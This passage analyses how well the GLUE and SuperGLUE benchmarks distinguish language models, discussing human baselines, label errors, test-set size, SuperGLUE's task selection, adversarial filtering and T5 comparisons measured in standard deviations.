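The comparison favours people. Items on which five people agree tend to be easy for people, so the human score would rise somewhat even if every guideline were perfect. WNLI also distorts the result. BERT's entry gives the same answer to every WNLI item, and its score dropped from 65.1 to 59.3 only because the unanimous items have a different mix of labels. That drop accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.6 points by which the gap grew.

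More direct evidence of doubtful labels comes from MNLI. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times and checked every answer on the 9,815 matched development items. Every run got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 (5.4% of the set) are arguably mislabelled. In one, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The label is "entailment", although the premise mentions no report. Others are labelled correctly but require counting, or knowing roughly how long a forearm is.

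Only 28% of the items in the MNLI development set produced different results across the 100 runs, so the rest did not help tell those runs apart.

### What happened with less training data

BERT had far more training examples than the crowdworkers on every task. To make the comparison fairer, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned the larger BERT again on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task. The MNLI column averages the task's two sections.

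| Training examples per task | GLUE score | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | QQP (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 89.2 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 85.7 | 37.2 | 51.2 |

BERT was 18.6 points behind people when fine-tuned on 500 examples, compared with 6.6 when fine-tuned on the full training sets. It lost its lead on MRPC and QQP at 1,000 examples. QNLI was the exception among the large tasks, perhaps because its text comes from Wikipedia, which BERT had seen in pretraining.

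This experiment shows that scarce data restores headroom, but it includes only one model, so it can't show whether scarce data also separates models. A test can leave every model far below people and still fail to tell the models apart. The human baseline table has better evidence on separation. BERT and multi-task BERT were 1.4 points apart on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and 15 points apart on RTE, which has about 2,500. Both tasks test entailment, and people find them about equally easy. The multi-task model trains on MNLI and RTE together, so it can apply what it learns from the large set to the small one. RTE accounted for about half of the 3.4-point difference between the two models' GLUE scores.

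Small training sets also make scores noisier, as the large differences between seeds on COPA showed. RTE has fewer than 5,000 training examples, so the 5,000-example condition repeated the original fine-tuning, yet the score was 69.2 instead of 70.1. Even so, a 15-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Nangia and Bowman recommended that later benchmarks focus on smaller training sets, and both went on to work on SuperGLUE.

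### Ceilings and small test sets

A task can stop separating models because the models' scores are near its ceiling or because it has too few test items. Card and colleagues measured how much small test sets limited GLUE. For each task scored by accuracy, they estimated the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest improvement over the best system of May 2020 that the test set could reliably detect. They used the test predictions of ten leading systems to estimate how often strong models agree.

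They then collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and compared the average claimed gain with the detectable gain. The rows below are ordered from the smallest test set to the largest, and all values are in percentage points.

| Task | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
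| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical gain was between a third and just over half of the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. Gains on the tasks with larger test sets look easier to detect, but some of the claimed gains were measured against baselines weaker than the best system of 2020. Card and colleagues therefore expected later improvements to be smaller on every task.

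They also reviewed the published comparisons, most of which had no significance test. They estimated that only 46% had adequate power and about 51% would have reached significance. These figures are approximate because they come from a regression that explains 69% of the variation in the size of the gains.

WNLI is the clearest case of a test with too few items. The best system scored 94.5%, and a new one would need a true accuracy of nearly 99.8% for the test to reliably show that it was better. Adding items would solve this. QNLI has 5,463 test items and can detect a difference of about half a point, but the best system had already reached 97.5%. That leaves room for at most four or five improvements of that size, or fewer if some labels are wrong. Harder items would help QNLI more than extra items of the same kind. SST-2 has both too few items and too little room for improvement. Card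 and colleagues advised researchers to enlarge or retire SST-2 and MRPC.

QQP still had room for many measurable improvements, because the best accuracy was 91% and its 391,000 test items are enough to detect a gain of a tenth of a point. But people agree poorly with its labels, and a model could raise its score by imitating the labelling conventions more closely.

By January 2022, the top systems on the GLUE leaderboard had almost the same score. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists nine systems with GLUE scores from 90.3 to 91.3. The paper's own model, Vega v1, was first with 91.3, and Microsoft's TuringNLR v5 was second with 91.2. Vega v1 was ahead because of WNLI, where it scored 97.9 and TuringNLR v5 scored 95.9. That difference is only three test items, but it adds 0.22 points to the GLUE score, more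 than Vega v1's whole lead. TuringNLR v5 had the higher average on the other eight tasks, 90.6 to 90.4.

Claims that models had surpassed people were equally weak. Microsoft announced that its model was the first to reach human parity on MNLI and RTE, the last two GLUE tasks where no system had done so. The margins were 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the human RTE score has a standard error of more than a point. Zhong and colleagues report that Vega v1 was the first to exceed people on SST-2 and WNLI. Its margin on SST-2 was 0.1 points, or about two items. The WNLI claim is doubtful because their own table lists another system at 96.6, also above the human score of 95.9.

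### Weaknesses that GLUE scores did not show

The models near the top of GLUE still failed on sentences that people find easy. Some of the evidence comes from a diagnostic set that was on the GLUE website from the beginning but does not count towards the score. Wang and colleagues wrote 550 sentence pairs for it and labelled each in both directions, making 1,100 entailment items. They tagged every item with the knowledge it requires, such as word meaning, sentence structure, logic or facts about the world. In many pairs, the sentences differ by only a few words. For instance, "Cape sparrows eat seeds" does not entail "Cape sparrows are eaten by seeds".

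Teams run their MNLI model on these items without further training. The score is R₃, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. The best baseline in the first GLUE paper reached 0.27. By mid-2019 the best systems reached 0.42, far below the human score of 0.80, even though the top GLUE score had just passed the human baseline. The human score came from experts, but crowdworkers whom Wang and colleagues later tested on a two-label version scored 0.77 on the corresponding metric, so expertise does not explain the gap.

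Models improved on double negation, but did worse than chance on some items that involve either the word "or" or a reversal of the usual direction of inference. (For example, "I own a dog" entails "I own an animal", but "I don't own an animal" entails "I don't own a dog".) Wang and colleagues caution against reading much into the absolute numbers. They chose the items to expose difficulties, not to represent ordinary English, so the set is better suited to finding weaknesses than to ranking models.

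All the early baselines also answered "entailment" too often. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models treated shared words as a sign of entailment. HANS, a 2019 test set, tests directly whether models do this. A simple rule such as "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer 'entailment'" gives the right answer on half of its items and the wrong answer on the other half. A model that follows the rule will wrongly accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

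McCoy and colleagues ran their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, which differed only in random seed, on HANS. Accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%.

A larger MNLI test set would not have revealed this, because the runs were about equally good at the kind of sentence MNLI contains and differed on a kind that is rare there. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, only some of which handle sentence structure properly.

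HANS also separates different models more widely than MNLI does. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), the smaller BERT, the larger BERT and RoBERTa-large score 82.6, 84.8 and 90.4 on MNLI, a spread of 7.8 points. On HANS they score 51.0, 57.2 and 75.9, a spread of 24.9. But each figure comes from a single run, and McCoy's 100 copies of one model varied so much that the 6-point gap between the two BERTs on HANS could easily be due to the random seed. RoBERTa's lead of almost 19 points over the larger BERT is more likely to be real.

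## How SuperGLUE's tasks were chosen

Wang and colleagues had already announced SuperGLUE as a replacement for GLUE by the time XLNet passed GLUE's human baseline in July 2019. They searched existing datasets for tasks that are easy for ordinary English speakers but hard for BERT.

### Six criteria and a public call

Wang and colleagues set six criteria for a task:

- Substance: it tests whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
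- Difficulty: current systems can't solve it, but most college-educated English speakers can. This excludes tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes.
- Evaluability: a program can compute a score that agrees well with human judgment. Some text generation tasks fail here because their automatic scores are unreliable.
- Public data: training data already exist, preferably with test labels that the organisers can keep private.
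- Format: inputs and outputs are fairly simple, so that teams have no reason to build a special model for each task.
- Licence: researchers may use and redistribute the data.

The difficulty criterion compares people with current systems. None of the six asks whether a task gives different scores to different systems.

A public call to language researchers drew about 30 proposals. Many were rejected because of their licence, their format or too little room for models to improve. Medical datasets, for example, usually require permission from their owners. QuAC, a dataset of question-and-answer dialogues, had a format so different from the others that teams might have focused on designing a model just for it.

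### Testing the remaining tasks on BERT and on people

For each remaining task, the organisers ran a BERT baseline and a human baseline. They dropped tasks that people needed extensive training to do or that BERT already did too well.

The human baselines followed the method Nangia and Bowman used for GLUE, with small differences. Crowdworkers practised on up to 30 development examples. Those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median then labelled test examples, usually 100 per task.

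Wang and colleagues published the results for several tasks they rejected. Correlations in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Rejected task | What a system must do | Metric | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Recognise paraphrases among sentences with scrambled words | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| Empathetic Reactions | Rate empathy and distress in reactions to news stories | Pearson correlation | 45 / 55 | 45 / 35 |
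| Quora Insincere Questions | Recognise questions that are not sincere | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| GAP | Decide which of two names, if either, a pronoun refers to | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Decide whether a label fits a word or phrase | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Decide whether a search query is well formed | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |

The SuperGLUE paper gives no numerical cutoff. The largest gap among these rejected tasks is 6.1 points, on Query Well-Formedness, and the smallest among the accepted tasks is 10.5 points, on WiC. The effective cutoff was therefore between these two values.

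A task can separate models even if BERT scores almost as well as people on it. BERT's F1 on Quora Insincere Questions was only 67.2, and a better model might have scored much higher. But when people do no better than BERT, the labels may be unclear, as they seem to be in GLUE's QQP. The human baseline was therefore also a rough check on the labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried, so this check could also rule out a good task.

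The list of tasks changed during 2019. The first version of the SuperGLUE paper announces seven tasks but describes only six, and a leftover table caption suggests that GAP was the seventh. The published version adds BoolQ and ReCoRD to the six, for a total of eight.

### The eight tasks

Six of the tasks were new. The other two, RTE and a reworked WNLI now called WSC, came from GLUE. The table gives the published test scores for people and for the larger BERT, fine-tuned separately on each task. The "constant answer" column shows the score for always giving the most common answer, or the nearest equivalent.

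| Task | What a system must decide | Training | Test | Metric | Constant answer | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy | 62.3 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | Does a text entail a clause embedded in it, contradict it, or neither? | 250 | 250 | F1 / accuracy | 21.7 / 48.4 | 75.7 / 83.6 | 95.8 / 98.9 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 400 | 500 | Accuracy | 50.0 | 70.6 | 100.0 |
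| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question about a passage are true? | 5,100 | 1,800 | F1 / exact match | 61.1 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 24.0 | 81.8 / 51.9 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills the blank in a sentence? | 100,730 | 10,000 | F1 / exact match | 33.4 / 32.5 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| RTE | Does one text entail another? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | 50.3 | 71.6 | 93.6 |
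| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 5,428 | 1,400 | Accuracy | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | Does a given pronoun refer to a given noun? | 554 | 146 | Accuracy | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| SuperGLUE score | | | | | 47.1 | 69.0 | 89.8 |

The human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD come from earlier studies, and the MultiRC score is based on only part of the test set. A later section discusses the weaknesses of these baselines.

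Two of the test set sizes in the published paper need correcting. It lists 300 test items for RTE, but the task uses the same data as in GLUE, and both TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and Hugging Face distribute it with 3,000. At BERT's accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points with 3,000 items and would be 2.6 with 300. For MultiRC, the paper lists 1,800 test answers to 166 questions. The distributed test set has 9,693 answer options, so these figures must be 1,800 questions about 166 passages. Each passage has almost eleven questions on average, so the results for the 1,800 questions are not fully independent.

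In one COPA item, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the system must choose whether the cause was "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut". The first is correct, because a shadow needs a source of light. Only the second repeats the word "grass", so a system that chose by counting shared words would get this item wrong.

In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both sentences always contain the word, so that overlap doesn't reveal the answer. One item pairs "Room and board" with "He nailed boards across the windows". The correct answer is "no" because "board" means meals in the first and planks in the second.

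Most of these tasks were about the right difficulty for the models of the day. BERT scored between 69.5 and 77.4 on BoolQ, COPA, RTE and WiC, and a somewhat better model would come closer to 81%, the accuracy at which two-choice items are most informative. The exception was WSC, on which BERT did no better than it would have by always giving the same answer.

### How the design affects separation

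#### Longer inputs and new formats

GLUE's inputs are single sentences or pairs of short texts. SuperGLUE adds whole passages, question answering and coreference (working out what a pronoun or other expression refers to). BERT is pretrained on pairs of text segments, so GLUE's format suited it and the models built on it. Tasks in other formats should reveal differences between models that sentence pairs don't, such as in how well they combine facts from distant parts of a passage.

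One drawback of this variety is that a score depends partly on how a team adapts its model to the task. The BERT baseline judges each MultiRC answer separately and can't compare the options. Wang and colleagues thought this probably explained its low exact-match score. Another team could score higher with the same pretrained model by changing only how it judges the answers.

#### Exact match in MultiRC

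In one MultiRC passage, Susan's first friend can't come to her birthday party because she is sick, but all five of Susan's friends turn up on the day. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. Three of the five possible answers are true, including "Yes, she was at Susan's party". A system gets an exact match only if it labels all five correctly.

Exact-match scoring makes gaps look wider. Suppose two models label 80% and 85% of options correctly, every question has five options, and errors are independent. Their exact-match scores are 0.80⁵ = 33% and 0.85⁵ = 44%, so a 5-point gap becomes almost 12 points. BERT's real results show the same pattern, with BERT 11.8 points behind people on F1 and 27.9 points behind on exact match.

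But exact match is also noisier, since it reduces five results to one. With 1,800 questions, the standard error of the weaker model's score rises from 0.42 to 1.11 points. The gap grows by a factor of 2.3 and the noise by 2.6, so in this example exact match separates the two models slightly less well. In practice, errors on the same question are probably related, which would make the loss of precision smaller. Exact match still has the advantages that guessing almost never produces a match and that a model gets no credit for accepting both "Yes" and "No".

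#### Small training sets

Three SuperGLUE tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples, compared with one in GLUE. If MultiRC is counted by question, only ReCoRD has more than 10,000, while four GLUE tasks have more than 60,000. With few examples, a model depends more on what it learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues expected that progress would require better ways to learn from few examples and to transfer knowledge between tasks.

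The same tasks produce much of the noise. COPA's scores vary widely with the random seed, and the tasks with the least training data also have the smallest test sets. At BERT's accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points on CB, 2.0 on COPA and 4.0 on WSC. These three tasks alone give BERT's overall SuperGLUE score a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the other five tasks and the seed add to it.

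#### Repairing WNLI

GLUE's WNLI reuses training premises in the development set with the opposite label, so a team with a very low score couldn't tell whether its model was weak or had memorised the training set. In SuperGLUE's version, no sentence appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The task is also different: a system decides whether a marked pronoun in a sentence refers to a marked noun, rather than whether one sentence follows from another.

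The repair allowed better models to score higher on WSC, but the first baselines all scored about the same. BERT scored 64.3, and both a simple model that averages word vectors and a baseline that always gives the same answer scored 65.1. WSC still accounted for 4.5 of the 20.8 points between BERT and people on SuperGLUE as a whole, more than a fifth of the benchmark's initial headroom.

The development set is also a poor guide to the test set. Wang and colleagues note that the development examples are ambiguous by design, so that changing one phrase changes what the pronoun refers to, while the test examples come from fiction and are more straightforward. The settings that work best on the development set may not work best on the test set.

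#### Submission limits

SuperGLUE's cap of six submissions a month reduces how much a team can gain from luck. If a team submits equally good versions of a system, and their test scores have a standard deviation of s, the best of six will on average be 1.3s above the mean. GLUE's limit of two a day allows about 60 submissions a month, the best of which would on average be about 2.3s above the mean. The cap nearly halves this advantage, but it doesn't reduce the luck involved in picking the best of many teams.

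To prevent shortcuts, the rules also bar teams from using the unlabelled test data to develop their systems and from sharing information between test examples. For WiC, teams may not use the sense-annotated dictionary sentences that its labels come from, since a system could look up the answers there.

### Choosing tasks by one model's mistakes

The organisers measured difficulty with a single kind of model, BERT, and its scores were noisy. Between the first and the published versions of the paper, BERT's F1 on CB fell from 80.6 to 75.7 and its accuracy on WSC from 68.5 to 64.3, while its exact match on MultiRC rose from 9.2 to 24.0. New training runs, corrected code or small changes to the data could each explain these shifts. The gap between BERT and people was 6.1 points on the rejected task closest to the cutoff and 10.5 on the accepted task closest to it. That 4.4-point difference is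 smaller than the shifts on CB and MultiRC, so a task near the cutoff could have been accepted because of one bad run.

The second problem is that other systems may be much closer to human performance than BERT is. On COPA, BERT was 29.4 points behind people, but the best system known in May 2019 was only 15.6 points behind. On RTE, BERT was 22 points behind, but the best systems of July 2019 were 7.3 points behind, not much more than the gap that ruled out Query Well-Formedness. Wang and colleagues reported both better results but still expected the remaining gap on RTE to be hard to close.

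Choosing tasks this way can also distort rankings. If two models are equally good overall but make different mistakes, keeping the tasks on which the first does badly will make the second look better. BERT and its close relatives might therefore rank lower on SuperGLUE than on an equally hard suite chosen without looking at BERT's results.

The most relevant evidence comes from test sets filtered one example at a time. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took the development sets of four tasks and removed the examples that were easy for a chosen model. Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, test entailment, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers repeated the process with 18 models as the filter, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

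Their method, AFLite, first uses a model lightly fine-tuned on the task to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then works in rounds. In each round, many simple classifiers learn to predict the label from these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data. If enough of them get a test example right, AFLite removes that example and starts another round with what is left. Phang and colleagues then scored all 18 models, fully fine-tuned in separate runs, on the remaining examples.

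Stronger filters produced harder test sets for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. When a model served as its own filter, it never rose in the ranking and almost always fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

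Phang and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtering may favour some models unfairly, or it may leave examples so hard that all models are close to guessing. The second probably explains much of the disorder on MNLI and SNLI, where all the models scored roughly 35% to 45% after strong filtering. Guessing on these tasks gives about 33%, and a few lucky answers can reverse the order of models that close together. But hard examples alone would not lower the rank of the model used for filtering in particular, so its drop in rank is better evidence of bias.

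They found signs of the same bias in ANLI, an entailment test for which people wrote examples to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa-large, which scored markedly below chance on both, while most other models scored around chance. This evidence is weaker because only two of the models they tested had been targets.

Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may be hard but fair, and others may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so a ranking that depends on them is hard to interpret.

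SuperGLUE's procedure should be much less vulnerable to these faults, although the study used none of its tasks. The organisers made about 30 decisions about whole datasets, whereas AFLite filters thousands of individual examples, so its selection can match one model's mistakes far more closely. The organisers also required that people do well on the tasks, which helps to exclude unclear labels, and in CB they kept only items with more than 80% agreement between annotators. Some penalty for BERT may remain, so a newer model's lead over it on SuperGLUE could be somewhat exaggerated. Comparisons between two models unrelated to BERT should be affected less.

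The unfiltered scores in the same study support the choice of harder tasks. The six strongest models scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI and 1.3 on SNLI, but their scores spanned 3.8 points on SocialIQA and 13.2 on Cosmos QA. Removing MNLI's easy examples, by contrast, made the task harder but the ranking less stable.

### Whether the tasks add up to language understanding

Difficulty is a weak reason for grouping these eight tasks. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked whether there was "a deeper motivation" for the choice and suggested sorting the tasks by the abilities they test. In the paper's first version, Wang and colleagues had already explained that they accepted any task that met their criteria and trusted that variety "would naturally emerge", rather than listing the skills that make up language understanding and finding a dataset for each.

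Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to this approach in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that a benchmark of general ability should choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They see a list of datasets that researchers happened to propose, filtered by licence, format and headroom, as closer to a convenience sample. (They attribute the 30 proposals to GLUE, but the proposals answered SuperGLUE's call.) They add that the tasks cover only English, mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, and neglect negation and pragmatics (how context affects meaning).

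The complaint about negation is only partly right, because SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's diagnostic set, which tests negation directly, although results on it don't count towards the score. The broader objection is harder to answer, because nothing in the selection procedure ensures that the eight tasks represent language understanding as a whole. A different set of proposals would have produced a different suite, and perhaps a different ranking of models.

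This objection is to the suite's validity and leaves open whether SuperGLUE separates models reliably. Raji and colleagues accept that such a collection can show how well a model's performance carries over from one included task to another, but they deny that this amounts to general language understanding.

Most of what Wang and colleagues say about their purpose is compatible with that. They describe SuperGLUE as "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding technologies ...", which does not imply that a system with a high score understands English. But the words "general-purpose language understanding" in the paper's title suggest that it does, and companies have interpreted high scores that way. Raji's group cites Microsoft, which in January 2021 called its model's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI".

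## How far apart the same models score on each suite

BERT scored 6.6 points below people on GLUE and 20.8 points below them on SuperGLUE (69.0 against 89.8). SuperGLUE therefore restored room for improvement, but that alone does not show that it separates models more sharply. Testing this requires scoring the same models on both suites and comparing the gaps between the models with the noise in each suite's scores.

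### Five sizes of T5

The best data come from Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* introduced T5. This Google model treats every task as turning one text into another, so on RTE, for example, it writes out the word "entailment". The researchers trained T5 in five sizes and scored each on the private test sets of both suites. They also trained a baseline version from scratch ten times, with a different seed each time, to see how much its scores varied.

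They measured this variation on the development sets, where their GLUE average leaves out WNLI. The table therefore includes a GLUE average without WNLI, calculated from their task scores.

| | Parameters | GLUE | GLUE without WNLI | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 77.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 82.7 | 83.2 | 76.2 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 86.4 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
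| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 90.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Spread | | 12.9 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| Standard deviation over ten baseline runs | | | 0.235 | 0.416 |
| Spread divided by standard deviation | | | 48 | 62 |

The spread on SuperGLUE is about twice the spread on GLUE, but the noise is 1.8 times as large. In standard deviations, SuperGLUE's advantage is only 28%, and most of that comes from the smallest model. The table below shows the gap between each model size and the next, with the number of standard deviations in brackets.

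| Step | GLUE without WNLI | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Small to Base | 4.8 (20) | 12.9 (31) |
| Base to Large | 3.3 (14) | 6.1 (15) |
| Large to 3B | 1.9 (8) | 4.1 (10) |
| 3B to 11B | 1.4 (6) | 2.5 (6) |

Between the two largest models, the suites do equally well. (The SuperGLUE task scores printed for T5-11B average 89.3, not the 88.9 that the paper gives. With 89.3, the last step is 7 standard deviations.)

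Ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so an advantage of 28% could easily be due to chance. Raffel and colleagues also assumed that their other models' scores vary as much as the baseline's. They did not test this on the larger models because repeating every experiment would have cost too much.

The ten runs also answered the same questions, so their variation doesn't include the luck of which questions are in the test set. By the standard error formula, with approximations for the tasks not scored by accuracy, this luck adds roughly 0.4 points of noise to T5-3B's GLUE score and only slightly more to its SuperGLUE score. The two amounts are similar because each suite has one task with only 146 test items. The spread is about 28 times the combined noise on GLUE and about 40 times on SuperGLUE, which makes SuperGLUE's advantage closer to 1.5 times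 than to 2 times.

### Models that are closer together

The T5 sizes are easy to rank correctly with either suite, since each model has about three to four times as many parameters as the one before. Researchers more often compare models of similar quality, such as two versions with slightly different pretraining.

Raffel and colleagues ran many such comparisons, changing one part of the baseline at a time. They scored these models on the same development sets as the ten baseline runs, so the standard deviations apply more directly. The table gives the score gap between the best and worst models in each of six comparisons.

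| What they varied | Models | GLUE range | In standard deviations | SuperGLUE range | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pretraining objective | 10 | 9.5 | 40 | 16.3 | 39 |
| How often the pretraining text repeats | 5 | 6.9 | 30 | 12.7 | 31 |
| Model size, training length or batch size | 5 | 2.9 | 12 | 6.7 | 16 |
| Source of the pretraining text | 6 | 2.6 | 11 | 5.2 | 13 |
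| Share of the text hidden in pretraining | 4 | 2.0 | 9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Length of the hidden passages | 5 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 | 5 |

In the typical experiment, the range on SuperGLUE is again about twice the range on GLUE, but only about 1.1 times as large when both are measured in standard deviations. The result also varies by experiment, with SuperGLUE better at showing the effect of the length of the hidden passages and GLUE better at showing the effect of how much text is hidden.

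One improvement showed up clearly on GLUE but not on SuperGLUE. Averaging the predictions of four separately trained models raised the GLUE score by 1.5 points, or 6 standard deviations, but the SuperGLUE score by only 0.4 points, or less than one standard deviation.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) provides a harder test. It compares eight versions of T5 that have the same number of parameters, use the same amount of computation, and differ only in the formula for one type of layer. In five versions, listed first in the table, this layer multiplies two transformed copies of its input, a design known as gating. The loss measures how badly a model predicts missing text after pretraining, so lower is better.

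| Version | Gated | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| Bilinear | Yes | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| ReLU | No | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |

The scores span 1.07 points on GLUE and 2.16 on SuperGLUE, so SuperGLUE's spread is again about twice as wide. If the noise is the same as in Raffel's ten runs, though, the spreads are much closer when measured in standard deviations, at 4.6 on GLUE and 5.2 on SuperGLUE.

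Eight equally good models would still get somewhat different scores, and the variance of those scores should be about the same as the variance between repeated runs of one model. The observed variance among the eight models is 2.3 times the run-to-run variance on GLUE and 3.0 times on SuperGLUE. With this many models and runs, the ratio would have to exceed 3.3 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither suite clearly shows that the models differ, though SuperGLUE comes closer.

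The top-scoring version also differs between the suites. ReGLU leads on GLUE, probably because of its high score on CoLA, one of GLUE's noisier tasks, but it is only fifth on SuperGLUE, where SwiGLU leads.

Pretraining loss gives an independent check on the two rankings. All five gated versions have a lower loss than the three ungated ones, and all five also score higher on SuperGLUE. On GLUE, one gated version scores below two ungated ones. SuperGLUE ranks 5 of the 28 pairs of versions in the opposite order from the loss, and GLUE ranks 8 that way. This is modest evidence for SuperGLUE, since changing one model's GLUE score by a tenth of a point would let GLUE separate the two groups as well.

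A model with a lower pretraining loss is also not always better at SuperGLUE tasks. *Scale Efficiently* (2021) compares over a dozen models that differ in shape, such as in their number of layers, and finds that a strong link between pretraining loss and model size largely disappears after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE.

### Weak models

SuperGLUE's harder tasks are less useful for telling weak models apart. Wang and colleagues tested a "bag-of-words" model, which averages the vectors of the words in a text and ignores their order. It scored 44.3 on SuperGLUE, lower than the 47.1 earned by always giving the most common answer.

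On five of the eight tasks (BoolQ, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC), the bag-of-words model scored within three points of a baseline that always gives the same answer. These tasks all have two choices, so the floor effect applies, and a slightly better weak model would probably get nearly the same score.

The bag-of-words model fell below the constant-answer baseline because it got an F1 of 0.0 on MultiRC, probably by rejecting every option. The baseline got 61.1, which is the F1 for accepting every option when 44% of them are correct. Had the bag-of-words model done the same, its SuperGLUE score would have been about 48, just above the baseline's. Both systems are near the floor, and their order depends on how F1 scores two equally uninformed strategies.

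GLUE spreads scores further apart than SuperGLUE at the low end. Always giving the same answer would score roughly 40 on GLUE, while the best early baseline with no pretraining beyond individual word vectors scored 63.7. The exception is WNLI. Nangia and Bowman noted that, as of May 2019, no system had beaten the score from always giving that task's most common answer.

Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline model on both suites with and without pretraining. Without pretraining, its score fell from 83.3 to 66.2 on GLUE and from 71.4 to 53.0 on SuperGLUE. The gaps are similar in points, at 17.1 and 18.3, but they amount to 73 standard deviations on GLUE and only 44 on SuperGLUE, so GLUE better separates a pretrained model from one without pretraining.

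Even T5-Small is partly below the range SuperGLUE measures well. It scored 46.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50. SuperGLUE thus measures stronger models better than GLUE does, but weaker models somewhat less precisely.

### Which tasks separate the models

The suite averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows how much each task contributes to separating T5-Base from T5-11B. It leaves out T5-Small, because of the floor effect, and WNLI, for which Raffel's group did not measure the noise. For tasks with two metrics, it uses the mean score and the mean standard deviation.

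| Task | Suite | Gap between Base and 11B | Standard deviation over runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | 19.2 | 0.37 | 51 |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | 9.8 | 0.37 | 27 |
| QQP | GLUE | 1.9 | 0.09 | 21 |
| MNLI | GLUE | 5.4 | 0.26 | 21 |
| CoLA | GLUE | 20.5 | 1.11 | 18 |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | 14.3 | 0.86 | 17 |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | 8.6 | 0.85 | 10 |
| STS-B | GLUE | 4.0 | 0.40 | 10 |
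| RTE | GLUE | 12.7 | 1.39 | 9 |
| RTE | SuperGLUE | 11.0 | 1.23 | 9 |
| QNLI | GLUE | 3.2 | 0.36 | 9 |
| COPA | SuperGLUE | 23.6 | 2.74 | 9 |
| WSC | SuperGLUE | 13.0 | 2.03 | 6 |
| SST-2 | GLUE | 2.3 | 0.57 | 4 |
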